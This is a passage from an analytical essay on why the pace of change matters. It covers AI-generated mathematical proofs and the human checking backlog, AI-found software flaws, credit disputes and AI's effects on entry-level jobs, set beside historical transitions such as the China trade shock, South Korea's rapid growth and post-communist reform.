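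The strain is real, but it has been fairly harmless so far because no one urgently needs to use an unchecked theorem. Mathematicians can start with the results that matter most to them and ignore the rest for years. Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested an even simpler remedy, that OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. If OpenAI had spread the release over two years, readers would have had the same manuscripts to check, but they could have used what they learned from the first hundred to improve the next.

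### Where checking caught up

The capacity to check proofs has also grown quickly. In May 2026, researchers at Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into formal proofs, but the result was full of errors. By early September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that experts accepted. Quanta Magazine reports that this took 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

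Mathematicians had a backlog of proofs to check long before AI started adding to it, and some of this new capacity went to that older work. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and his corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages, so few people could check all of it. On 10 November 2026, researchers reported a formal verification. A company called Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

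Recent work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how much faster software can check a formal proof than people can check a written one. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, runs to 900 pages in draft. Masullo had shown it to colleagues months earlier, and they were still working through it.

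Human judgment is still the slower part when the question is harder to state. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists had to confirm as a committee that the Lean version expressed the right problem. They said they were satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

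Fifteen days is extremely fast for a problem of this importance. But at that pace, one committee would get through about 24 results a year and need fifteen years for the 372 groups in the October release. Most of them should be easier than Yang–Mills, and mathematicians could form more committees. Even so, the number of people who can compare a difficult statement with its Lean version could become the new limit on the pace once computers do the rest.

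Skipping that comparison also causes confusion. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Anyone who studied the paper to understand the verified proof might therefore have been studying a different argument.

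Software developers have a similar check called code review. A programmer proposes a change in a *pull request*, and colleagues decide whether to merge it into the main program. If it causes trouble later, they can revert it. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests had doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. If the merge rate is the share of requests that reviewers accept, twice as many changes were being merged, with no sign that a larger share of them had to be reverted.

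That looks like successful absorption, and it should count against the idea that any doubling of output overwhelms reviewers. But people revert only the mistakes they notice, and a hurried reviewer could approve code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years. The result also concerns only one stage. Demirer and colleagues found that much larger increases in coding activity led to only modest increases in releases, so the work may pile up at another stage.

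### Flaws waiting for repair

A backlog does more damage when waiting is dangerous. When an AI system finds a security flaw in a widely used program, the program's users benefit only if someone fixes the flaw before an attacker finds it.

The people who deal with such flaws were behind even before the latest models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a database that adds technical details to public reports of software vulnerabilities. In March 2025 it said it was processing new reports at about its old rate, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. This is almost the same situation as in the last row of the queue table, but with a much smaller excess. Humans found many of those flaws, so AI can't be the only cause of the backlog.

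AI could make the excess much larger. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that more than 99% of those it had found were still unpatched. That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic had found many of the flaws only recently, and even a diligent maintainer needs time to write and test a repair. The share of the same flaws still unpatched six months later would be a much better measure of whether repairs were keeping up.

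False reports take up reviewers' time too. Volunteers maintain much shared software, including curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Someone could produce one in minutes, but a volunteer might need hours to confirm it was nonsense. Ending the rewards gave people less reason to send such reports, at the risk of losing some good ones.

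Of the cases here, this one best matches what the worry about speed predicts. Almost everyone wants safer software, and making it safer requires finding its flaws. But if finding flaws speeds up and repairing them does not, there may be a period in which more people know how to break into a system and the system is no safer. A hospital that cannot switch off its computers to install a repair would be in that position even if the repair already existed.

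### Who gets the credit, and does anyone understand it?

More reviewers would help with unread proofs and unrepaired software. They would do much less for some of the other disputes of 2026.

Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. The dispute concerns a single discovery, so a backlog didn't cause it. Records of the work might settle the factual questions, such as what the Copenhagen group knew and what Claude added. The rest of the dispute is about who deserves credit. A biologist who spends four years finding most of an answer and then uses an AI system to finish it would ordinarily expect credit for the discovery, but scientists haven't settled how much credit the company behind the system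 deserves.

The Navier–Stokes solution led to a similar argument. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 people signed a statement criticising the company for announcing the result without taking the time to write it up properly and cite earlier work.

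Disputes about credit can arise even if nobody suspects misconduct. In August, OpenAI published a proof that some groups, a kind of algebraic object, lack a property called soficity. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge told Scientific American that he was stunned at first, then found that the proof combined ideas already in the literature. Human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas, but they can usually say whose paper they read, and they are expected to cite it. A model may have absorbed the same idea from a hundred papers, and the normal standard of citation doesn't make clear which of them it should name. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already listed missing attribution among five risks of AI in mathematics, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

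The dispute about understanding is more fundamental, because it concerns what mathematics is for. The five physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said of its 1,147-page written version, "we do not claim to fully understand". OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, removed some technical complications from the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London argues that mathematicians have never aimed merely to prove results, and that they also need to know why a result is true. Kim and Caraiani spoke to the Financial Times, whose report 72news.ru relays in *FT* (2026).

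Part of this is still a workload problem. The advisory group called the October release the start of a process and said that people need time to understand the results and fit them into existing knowledge, as reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences for this purpose. If enough good mathematicians spend a few years on the proofs, they may come to understand most of them and perhaps find ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. Kim's experience also shows that a result can be useful before anyone understands its proof.

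People would still have to decide how much understanding they want to fund. While humans wrote the proofs, at least one person usually understood each argument, and everyone else got that understanding as a by-product of the proof. Now a mathematician could spend three years working out why a theorem is true after a computer has confirmed that it is, and a university would have to decide whether that work deserves a doctorate. Its examiners' rules about original results date from a time when finding a proof and understanding it were nearly the same job.

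Some mathematicians reject the whole approach. The Association for Human Mathematics, which reportedly has 752 members, said that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* also reports the advisory group's concern that companies using private models could create a two-tier system and leave the rest of the field behind. Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who called the release the beginning of a new era, according to Infobae. All of them presumably want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but checking proofs faster can't settle their disagreement about who should find out, how, and what everyone else should do afterwards.

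Younger mathematicians have less time to wait for an answer. Buckmaster said the release had wiped out the research programmes of many people early in their careers. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* that some of them now fear their own use of AI tools contributed to the results, and that they may become more reluctant to use the tools or discuss unfinished work. A fourth-year doctoral student may be pleased that someone has solved her problem, but she still has to find another before her funding runs out.

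## When faster change costs more to adjust to

The months she spends looking for a new problem are an *adjustment cost*, a loss from the process of changing, on top of any loss from the new state. Doctoral students faced such losses before AI, since rivals have always solved their problems from time to time. But a supervisor with one such student can usually suggest another problem. After a release like OpenAI's, many students need new problems at once, and their supervisors may run out of good suggestions. Faster change raises the total adjustment cost when losses that arrive together are worse than the same losses spread out.

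### Three ways cost can depend on speed

Suppose a change of size D takes T years, so its speed is D/T. If the yearly cost of adjusting is proportional to the square of speed, it is k(D/T)², where k is a constant, and the total over T years is kD²/T. Making the same change ten times faster multiplies the yearly cost by a hundred and divides the number of years by ten, so the total is ten times higher. If the yearly cost is proportional to speed itself, the total is the same at any pace. If each year of disruption costs a fixed amount, a faster change costs less in total because it takes fewer years.

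The table shows these three cases for a change that would cost 30 units if it took thirty years.

| Cost per year | Total cost | Over 30 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square of speed | kD²/T | 30 | 300 |
| Proportional to speed | cD | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed | fT | 30 | 3 |

British pensions are an example of the first. In 1995 Parliament decided to raise women's state pension age from 60 to 65 in steps between 2010 and 2020. In 2011 it sped up the later steps and added a further rise to 66. Some women in their late fifties learned that they would wait up to 18 months longer than they had planned, and had six or seven years to prepare. To replace 18 months of pension, a woman with eighteen years' notice has to save a twelfth of a year's pension annually, while a woman with six years' notice has to save a quarter. The total is the same, but people first give up what they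 will miss least, so saving three times as much each year probably hurts more than three times as much. If it hurts nine times as much, as the square implies, six years of it are three times as bad as eighteen years of the smaller saving.

The end of analogue television broadcasts in the United States in 2009 is a fair example of proportional cost. A household with an old set and an aerial needed a converter box, which cost about the same however many other households bought one that year, so the total cost depended mainly on the number of old sets. This held only up to a point. The government's subsidy scheme for the boxes reached its spending limit in January, and Congress postponed the switch from February to June.

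The switch to euro cash shows why a faster change can cost less. In January 2002 shops began accepting both euros and the old national currency, giving change in euros and storing the old cash. Each week of handling both cost roughly the same, so governments ended the overlap within two months. Extending it to ten years would have raised the total cost without benefiting anyone.

A large change usually has all three kinds of cost, so the pace with the lowest total cost may lie between the fastest and the slowest. The total gap in the two-clock model behaves like the proportional case.

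### Retirement and retraining

Economists have studied adjustment costs most closely in employment, where simple arithmetic gives one reason to expect speed to matter. If a factory has 1,000 workers spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 64, about 22 retire each year. If it closes gradually over 45 years and hires nobody, no one has to lose a job. If it closes over 30 years, at least a third of the workers have to leave before retirement, and if it closes over three years, 93% do. Closing ten times faster therefore displaces nearly three times as many people, far less than the hundredfold increase we would see if displacement rose with the square of speed.

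The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026) describes another reason in *Too Fast to Adjust*. In his model, AI eventually automates a fixed share of jobs, and only the speed varies. Displaced workers wait to retrain, and some give up and leave work for good. If a fifth of all jobs eventually disappear, most of them within about 22 years, losses peak at 1% of all jobs a year. If most of them disappear within about two years, losses peak at 10% a year. In the model, more workers give up in the second case, even though the same number lose their jobs.

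That prediction depends on an assumption about discouragement. In the simplest version of the model, the number of people who finish retraining rises in step with the number waiting. If waiting workers gave up at a constant rate, the same share would leave for good at any speed, and the cost would be proportional. Fast automation does extra damage in the model because Levy Yeyati assumes people give up more readily when newcomers crowd the queue and wages in the remaining jobs fall. Both effects are plausible, but the model does not test them. In a second paper, *Too Old to Adjust*, he adds that older workers complete retraining less often and give up more, so the same speed of automation costs an ageing workforce more.

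His historical example is Henry Ford's factory at Highland Park. Ford reorganised it around the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914, and output per worker tripled within eighteen months. But annual turnover reached 370%, so Ford had to fill each job between three and four times a year. He responded by more than doubling pay, to five dollars a day. Levy Yeyati blames the pace of the change. However, many workers left because they hated the assembly line, and they might have hated it as much if Ford had taken ten years to install it.

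### What Chinese imports did to American towns

The best evidence on how workers adjust to a large shock comes from trade. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Most economists had expected American workers to move between industries and regions, which would have spread the losses thinly across everyone with similar skills.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) tested this in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* by comparing commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. A zone that made furniture faced far more Chinese competition than one that didn't. American demand could have affected both imports and jobs, so they isolated the part of import growth that matched China's rising exports to other rich countries.

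Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age people in US manufacturing jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. About 86% of this loss appeared as a fall in total employment, so other industries made up for very little of it. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but its effects on jobs and incomes persisted through 2019. Few people moved away from the affected areas, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. Even with generous estimates of how much shoppers saved, a substantial share of commuting zones ended up poorer in absolute terms, although the country as a whole gained slightly.

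This method compares harder-hit places with others. As AEI's *You Autor Know* points out, it does not directly measure the effect on the whole country. The economist Marianne Bertrand (2021) also questioned how much of the national decline in manufacturing the shock explained, but she accepted that it may have left some communities worse off for a long time.

Later work followed individual workers as well as places. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the exposed areas more than regained their lost jobs after 2010, but the exposed workers on average did not recover. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, total employment in these areas was up by about two percentage points by 2019. The new jobs were mostly in services such as shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and many paid poorly. Most went to immigrants and to people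 who had been too young to work when the shock came. Former factory workers seldom took these jobs or moved to another area. Those without a degree and those who had earned the least before the shock did worst.

Much of the town's recovery came from different people, so comparing the town in 2000 with the town in 2019 could overstate how well the people living there in 2000 had adapted. Public opinion often changes the same way, as younger generations replace older ones.

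None of this shows that a slower shock would have done less harm, since every area faced the Chinese competition over the same years. Coal is a discouraging comparison, because areas that depended on it still had depressed employment more than 25 years after coal jobs began to decline in 1980. The availability of new work also mattered. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain because their exports to China grew strongly. If Chinese imports had arrived over sixty years, many workers would have retired before their jobs disappeared, but a town with one industry and nothing to replace it could still have declined.

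### Computers waited for the young

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) looks at why some workers move and others don't in two earlier transitions, the spread of new manufacturing methods after 1900 and of computers and communications technology after 1980. It uses American census data on men to compare how quickly employment grew in the occupations that each technology favoured.

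Occupations tied to manufacturing grew soon after 1900, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. Wages there rose little because enough workers moved in. In the computer era, pay in the occupations favoured by the new technology jumped during the 1980s, but employment in them did not grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000. Nearly all the growth came from younger workers. After forty years, employment had shifted only about half as much as in the earlier period.

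Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to *skill specificity*, meaning how far the skills a new technology rewards differ from those people already have. They scored occupations on their mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The growing factory jobs of 1900 resembled other jobs of the time, but the computer-intensive jobs of 1980 did not. Nobody collected detailed task data in 1900, so they applied modern scores to the older jobs. But the main alternative explanation, that changing jobs was easier in 1900, is hard to believe, because it often meant leaving a farm for a city with much less help during the transition.

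In one economic model, an economy gains less from a new technology when workers take longer to move into new kinds of work, because higher consumption arrives later and goes mostly to future generations. If older workers could move more easily, the loss from slow adjustment would fall by a third. This is evidence against assuming that slower change is kinder. If computers had arrived more slowly, a 50-year-old clerk would have had more time to reach retirement, but she would not have become a programmer, and everyone else would have waited longer for the benefits.

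AI's place in this comparison is still uncertain. If people can direct AI systems in ordinary language, an experienced nurse or builder might learn to use them more easily than an earlier generation learned to program. But if the jobs that remain need rare scientific skills, most adults will be far from qualified, and the economy may again not adjust until their children start work.

### A race between automation and investment

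Wages could fall even if every worker could change jobs overnight. Korinek and Suh (2024) show how in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which models work as many small tasks. Machines can do the simpler tasks, and advancing technology steadily raises the share they can do. The tasks complement each other, so a lot of one is of little use without enough of the others.

This example uses their production function with invented numbers. It has one unit of labour, and a unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as a unit of labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks are poor substitutes.

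| Share of tasks automated | Units of capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 75% | 9 | 8 | 4 |

In the first row, people are scarce because half the tasks still need them, and everything the machines produce depends on those tasks. In the second row, machines can do more of the tasks, but nobody has built more machines. People crowd into the remaining quarter of the tasks, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Output rises by a third, but the wage falls by more than half. In the third row, investment has tripled the capital. The machines do far more, so the tasks that only people can do become scarce again, and the wage is higher than before automation advanced.

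Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. A software release might automate a task in thousands of offices within months, but people need years to save for and build the computers, robots and factories that would make the remaining human work more valuable. In one of their scenarios, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they then recover as capital catches up. Slower automation might have avoided the collapse. The cost of speed in this case can be zero while investment keeps up with automation and large once it falls behind, a pattern that doesn't match any of the three simple shapes.

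Speed matters much less if machines eventually do everything. In the model, wages then collapse however much people save, and a slower pace only postpones the collapse. The case for giving investment time to catch up therefore depends on some work staying too hard to automate, or on people choosing to reserve some jobs for humans, as they might with priests and judges. The main model also assumes that all workers are alike and can switch tasks freely. Real workers might face both falling wages and the difficulty that displaced factory workers had in finding new jobs.

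### Why AI might be harder to adjust to

Amodei makes a similar argument about jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but relies on more than speed. About 250 years ago, he notes, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and as machines took over the work, people moved to factories and later offices. He would bet against AI following that pattern. He argues that people and labour markets react slowly, so faster progress will make the transition unusually painful, although speed alone does not prevent an eventual recovery.

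His other reasons concern what work people could still find. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could normally try another. AI could disrupt all three at once, and then do many of the new jobs that would otherwise have replaced them. It also seems to match less able workers first and then more able ones, which would hurt people held back by general ability rather than by a missing qualification. And AI companies quickly find and fix the weaknesses that would have left part of the work to people.

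These reasons would apply even if AI progressed slowly. But AI's breadth makes fast change harder to adjust to, because it removes the kind of nearby jobs that made the manufacturing transition after 1900 so quick. A displaced paralegal who could have become a junior accountant in a year might instead need four years to become a nurse. If AI is as broad as Amodei expects, waiting longer for a recovery might not help her.

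### Fewer first jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for early signs of this in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In November 2025 they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. In an August 2026 revision with data up to June, they put the gap at 19%. Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* gives the figure for July 2025 as 15%.

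The 19% figure compares young workers' employment in more and less exposed jobs, and is not the share who lost their jobs. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. If both groups started at 100, they are now at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and wages changed little.

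AI may not have caused all of this. Interest rates rose in 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work made it easier to send some jobs elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that none of these fully explained the gap. It remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) notes that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was common, and that the ADP data show larger differences than national surveys. The researchers call the results descriptive, not causal.

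Unemployment figures look less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a government survey for June to August 2026, when the newest graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment had not spiked compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly that summer either. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations people can do remotely.

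Both results can be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a hotel instead widens the payroll gap without adding to unemployment. That gap had also been growing for several years, so comparing one summer with those just before it could miss much of the effect. Together, the two studies suggest that some young people are starting in different jobs than they once would have, and that most are still finding work.

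Workers also differ in how easily they could adapt to losing a job. In early 2026 Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre scored American occupations on workers' savings, age, transferable skills and access to other local jobs. Most workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were fairly well placed to change jobs. But about six million workers, or about 4% of the workforce, were in highly exposed occupations and had poor prospects of adapting. Many were secretaries and clerks, and the great majority were women. The scores are predictions rather than records of how workers coped after losing a job. They also depend on other jobs still being available, which Amodei doubts.

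The payroll data show firms adjusting in an unusual way, by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing staff. This spares most of their current workers, much as when a factory shrinks through retirement. But in the transitions that followed computers and Chinese imports, young people entering work did most of the adapting. If AI closes the jobs where they would start, the economy may lose the group it previously relied on to adjust.

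### What money can and cannot replace

A government could in principle replace a lost wage exactly, but it would find it harder to replace what people learn at work. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior tasks are valuable partly because they prepare workers for harder ones, so automating them may disrupt how people learn skills. A 24-year-old could receive the full salary of the job she didn't get and still not know, at 35, how to run a difficult negotiation. Training could provide some of that knowledge. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers are losing ground mainly in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers are gaining in work that relies on knowledge from practice. Junior jobs are one of the main ways to get that practice.

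Firms may not protect enough of these jobs by themselves. If a law firm trains a junior for five years and she then leaves for a competitor, the competitor gets much of the benefit. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate the junior work and hire experienced people from elsewhere, even if all the firms would later regret the resulting shortage of experienced people.

Money can replace part of a loss tied to a place, but it has to go to the right recipient. When Chinese imports closed factories, house prices and local tax revenue fell, and public services suffered. Paying each dismissed worker would not have reopened a school, though enough payments might have kept more shops in business. A grant to the town could have done more.

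Lost social standing is even harder to make up for with money. People who lose their jobs often become much less satisfied with life than the fall in income alone would explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that Germans who were out of work until retirement became markedly more satisfied with life when they officially became pensioners, although they had no job before or after. Their view of themselves seems to have improved, since nobody expects a pensioner to work.

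This finding is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a change in norms could remove some of the pain without creating any jobs. If people came to regard a life without paid work as respectable at 40, losing a job at 40 might hurt much less. But such a norm could take decades to settle, while a government can send out cheques within weeks. During the transition, many people might have enough money but still feel that they had failed.

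### Can faster growth pay for the losses?

The best reply is that faster growth would make the losers easy to compensate. Compared with the first row of the automation table, workers in the second row lose 1.25 units of income and the owners of capital gain 2.25. The owners could make up the whole loss and still be one unit better off. Even a large shock looks affordable if growth is fast enough. If wages are 60% of national income and a tenth of workers lose half their pay, replacing the lost pay takes 3% of national income, which an economy growing at 10% a year would add in less than four months. Amodei expects AI to make the economy so much larger that governments could redistribute through progressive taxes, and companies might keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of economic value.

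This reply is strong for ordinary loss of income. The number of displaced workers alone doesn't measure the harm of a fast transition, because slower growth would spare some people a difficult change but leave less money to help those who still faced one.

Experience with Chinese imports suggests that the gains from AI may not reach the workers it displaces. The United States had run a programme for workers displaced by trade since 1962, and the country as a whole gained from the trade. Yet Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that extra government payments offset only a small part of the lost income in the affected areas. Most of those payments came through Social Security and Medicare, which were not designed to compensate for trade losses. Gains from AI could be much larger than the gains from that trade, and they might be easier to find and tax if a few companies received most of them. But those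 companies would also have more influence over tax laws, as Amodei fears.

Governments would also have to decide whom to pay. When a factory closes, they can identify the workers from its list of employees. But when a firm hires forty graduates instead of fifty, nobody can say which ten would have got the jobs, and those ten may not know they lost anything. A general payment to all young adults would reach them, but it would cost more and still not teach them the work. Some of the losers might live in another country. If an American AI system replaces a call centre in Manila, the extra tax revenue may go to the US government, which has no legal duty to pass it on.

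In the imaginary country, the pensions at least look affordable. If each of the 3 million extra people over 80, in a population of 60 million, draws a pension worth a third of average national income per person, the extra cost is about 1.7% of national income. An economy growing at 10% a year would add that much in about two months, while one growing at 2% would take about ten months. If growth is fast enough, the finance minister might not have to tell a woman of 64 to work until she is 72. But the extra income would not go into the pension fund automatically. The minister would still need to get a new tax through the legislature before the fund ran out.

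## What earlier rapid transitions show

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *Suicide* (1897) that sudden prosperity raises the suicide rate much as a financial crash does. He would therefore have expected trouble from a rapid transition even if pensions were fully funded.

In Durkheim's account, hunger stops after a meal, but nothing in human nature limits how much comfort or status a person desires. He thought public opinion sets that limit by attaching to each occupation a rough standard of living that its members can hope for and other people think fair. A sudden rise in wealth upsets these expectations, and "a new scale cannot be immediately improvised". In effect, he was claiming that norms about what to want take a long time to settle. Until they do, people can't tell which hopes are reasonable, so they want more than they can get and take little pleasure in what they have.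 Durkheim called this condition *anomie*, a lack of rules.

His evidence includes Italy after unification in 1870. Industry grew fast and wages rose by an estimated 35% between 1873 and 1889, but yearly suicides rose from 29 per million people in 1864–70 to about 41 in 1877. He also counted 567 suicides in Paris during the seven months of the 1889 world fair, up from 517 in the same months of 1888. Suicides fell slightly in the other five months.

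These figures are weak evidence. Two counts of that size often differ by 30 or more by chance, and the fair filled Paris with visitors. Durkheim also blames prosperity for a 90% rise in Prussian suicides between 1875 and 1886. But those years followed the crash of 1873, which he blames for extra suicides in Vienna and Frankfurt. He also doesn't compare his cases with a country that became equally rich more slowly.

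In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) argued more broadly that the rate of change often matters as much as its direction. His example is Tudor England, where landowners enclosed open fields and commons, often to turn ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool later supplied a large industry, but many villagers lost their homes and work. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown tried to restrain the landowners. Enclosure went ahead anyway, so later historians called the Crown's laws useless. Polanyi replied that a law that fails to stop a change can still slow it enough for people to find other work. For him, the outcome depended on how fast the change came relative to how fast people could adjust, the same ratio that matters in the two-clock model.

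Polanyi doesn't measure how much the laws slowed enclosure. He admits that landowners packed juries with their servants, and that some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. The historian J. R. Wordie later estimated that landowners enclosed about 2% of England in the sixteenth century and 24% in the seventeenth. The Crown may have held landowners back for a century, or the early threat may have been smaller than it looked. Enclosure is also a poor example of an endorsed goal. Villagers thought landowners were taking what belonged to them. Slower enclosure would have given villagers time to find work, but it wouldn't have made the taking fair.

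A better test would compare places that reached a similar goal, one that most people wanted, at different speeds.

### South Korea and Britain

By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 prices, South Korea's income per head rose from about $1,200 in 1960 to nearly $20,000 in 2008. Britain's rose from about $1,250 in 1700 to $20,000 around 2001. South Korea therefore achieved in 48 years an increase that took Britain three centuries. Life expectancy in South Korea rose from 62 in 1970 to more than 83 in 2023.

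Most South Koreans wanted to escape poverty, but they had much less say over how the country pursued that goal. Park Chung-hee, who had taken power in a coup, gave himself near-dictatorial powers in 1972, partly in the name of economic catch-up. Voters could not directly elect a president again until 1987.

The sociologist Kyung-Sup Chang, in *East Asia's Condensed Transition to Second Modernity* (2010), calls the result *compressed modernity*, in which economic, political and cultural changes happen so quickly that old and new ways of life exist together and affect each other. Much of his argument concerns families, who went on paying for schooling, care and old age because public services remained limited while industry grew rapidly. Some fathers, known as "wild geese", work in Korea and occasionally fly abroad to see the wives and children they have sent there for an education. Chang thinks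 such burdens frighten many young people away from marriage and children, though few of them have found a satisfying way to live outside the family. In a 2025 lecture, summarised in SNU Contemporary Korean Studies' *Compressed Modernity and Its Risks* (2025), he added that relying on families once helped the country grow but now passes instability and inequality on to later generations.

Chang's work is an interpretation, and the statistics support some parts of it better than others. They support it well on poverty in old age. South Korea started its national pension in 1988 and didn't extend it to everyone until 1999. A man who turned 60 in 1990 had worked through almost the whole boom but could have paid in for two years at most. He had probably expected to live with his children, who might by then have moved to Seoul and be spending their spare money on tutors. In 2020 about 40% of South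 Koreans over 65 had incomes below half the national median, compared with an average of 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

This gap opened because South Korea industrialized within one working life, and a contributory pension takes most of a working life to build. But it lasted as long as it did because of policy. The government could have afforded to pay old people directly out of taxes long before 2008, when it introduced a small basic pension.

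Suicide rates in South Korea and Taiwan fit Durkheim's theory badly. South Korea recorded fewer than 10 suicides per 100,000 people in 1990, after three decades of very rapid economic growth. The rate jumped during the 1997–98 financial crisis and peaked at almost 32 in 2011, when growth was much slower. Early records may have missed some suicides, but probably not enough to reverse this pattern. Taiwan grew about as fast from a similar starting point, and its rate in 2010 was little more than half of South Korea's. Money may have mattered more than expectations, since the suicide rate among South Koreans over 65 roughly halved between 2010 and 2022, while the basic pension was growing. A ban on the weedkiller paraquat, a common means of suicide, explains part of that fall.

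The best evidence that speed had an effect of its own comes from birth rates. In the demographic transition, birth rates usually fell later than death rates. South Korea's then kept falling, from about six births per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (2024), the economist Claudia Goldin compared six countries that grew rich fairly steadily, including Sweden, France and the United States, with six that grew rich in a late burst, including South Korea, Japan, Italy and Spain. Birth rates have fallen further in the second group. Goldin argues that women's education and job prospects changed within a generation, while men kept their parents' ideas about who does the housework. Women in Japan and Italy do about three hours more housework a day than men, while women in Sweden do less than one hour more.

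This is unequal acceleration within a marriage, and it did not take a disaster in any of the countries to cause it. With only twelve countries, though, Goldin can't rule out that the countries that grew late simply had more traditional families to begin with. A low birth rate is also not wholly a loss, since some of these women are having the number of children they want.

### Fast and slow reform after communism

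The end of communism in Europe provides more countries to compare, and the outcomes were far worse. Between 1990 and 1995 the former Soviet states had an estimated 7 million more premature deaths than expected, 4 million of them in Russia. Working-age men were the most affected group.

Many Russians had wanted reform. In a referendum in April 1993, more than a year after the government freed most prices, 53% of voters approved of its economic and social policies. Joseph Stiglitz, in his foreword to Polanyi's book, uses Russia as an example of what happens when a government ignores Polanyi's point about pace. The government created markets before it had the laws and institutions they depend on. The economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from 2% to nearly 50%.

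The dispute over whether the speed of the transition killed people began with Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*. They studied death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. A country counted as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After allowing for income, price reforms and other differences, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in male death rates. They suspected that unemployment was the main link. In countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a church, union, club or similar body, the estimated rise was only 3.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

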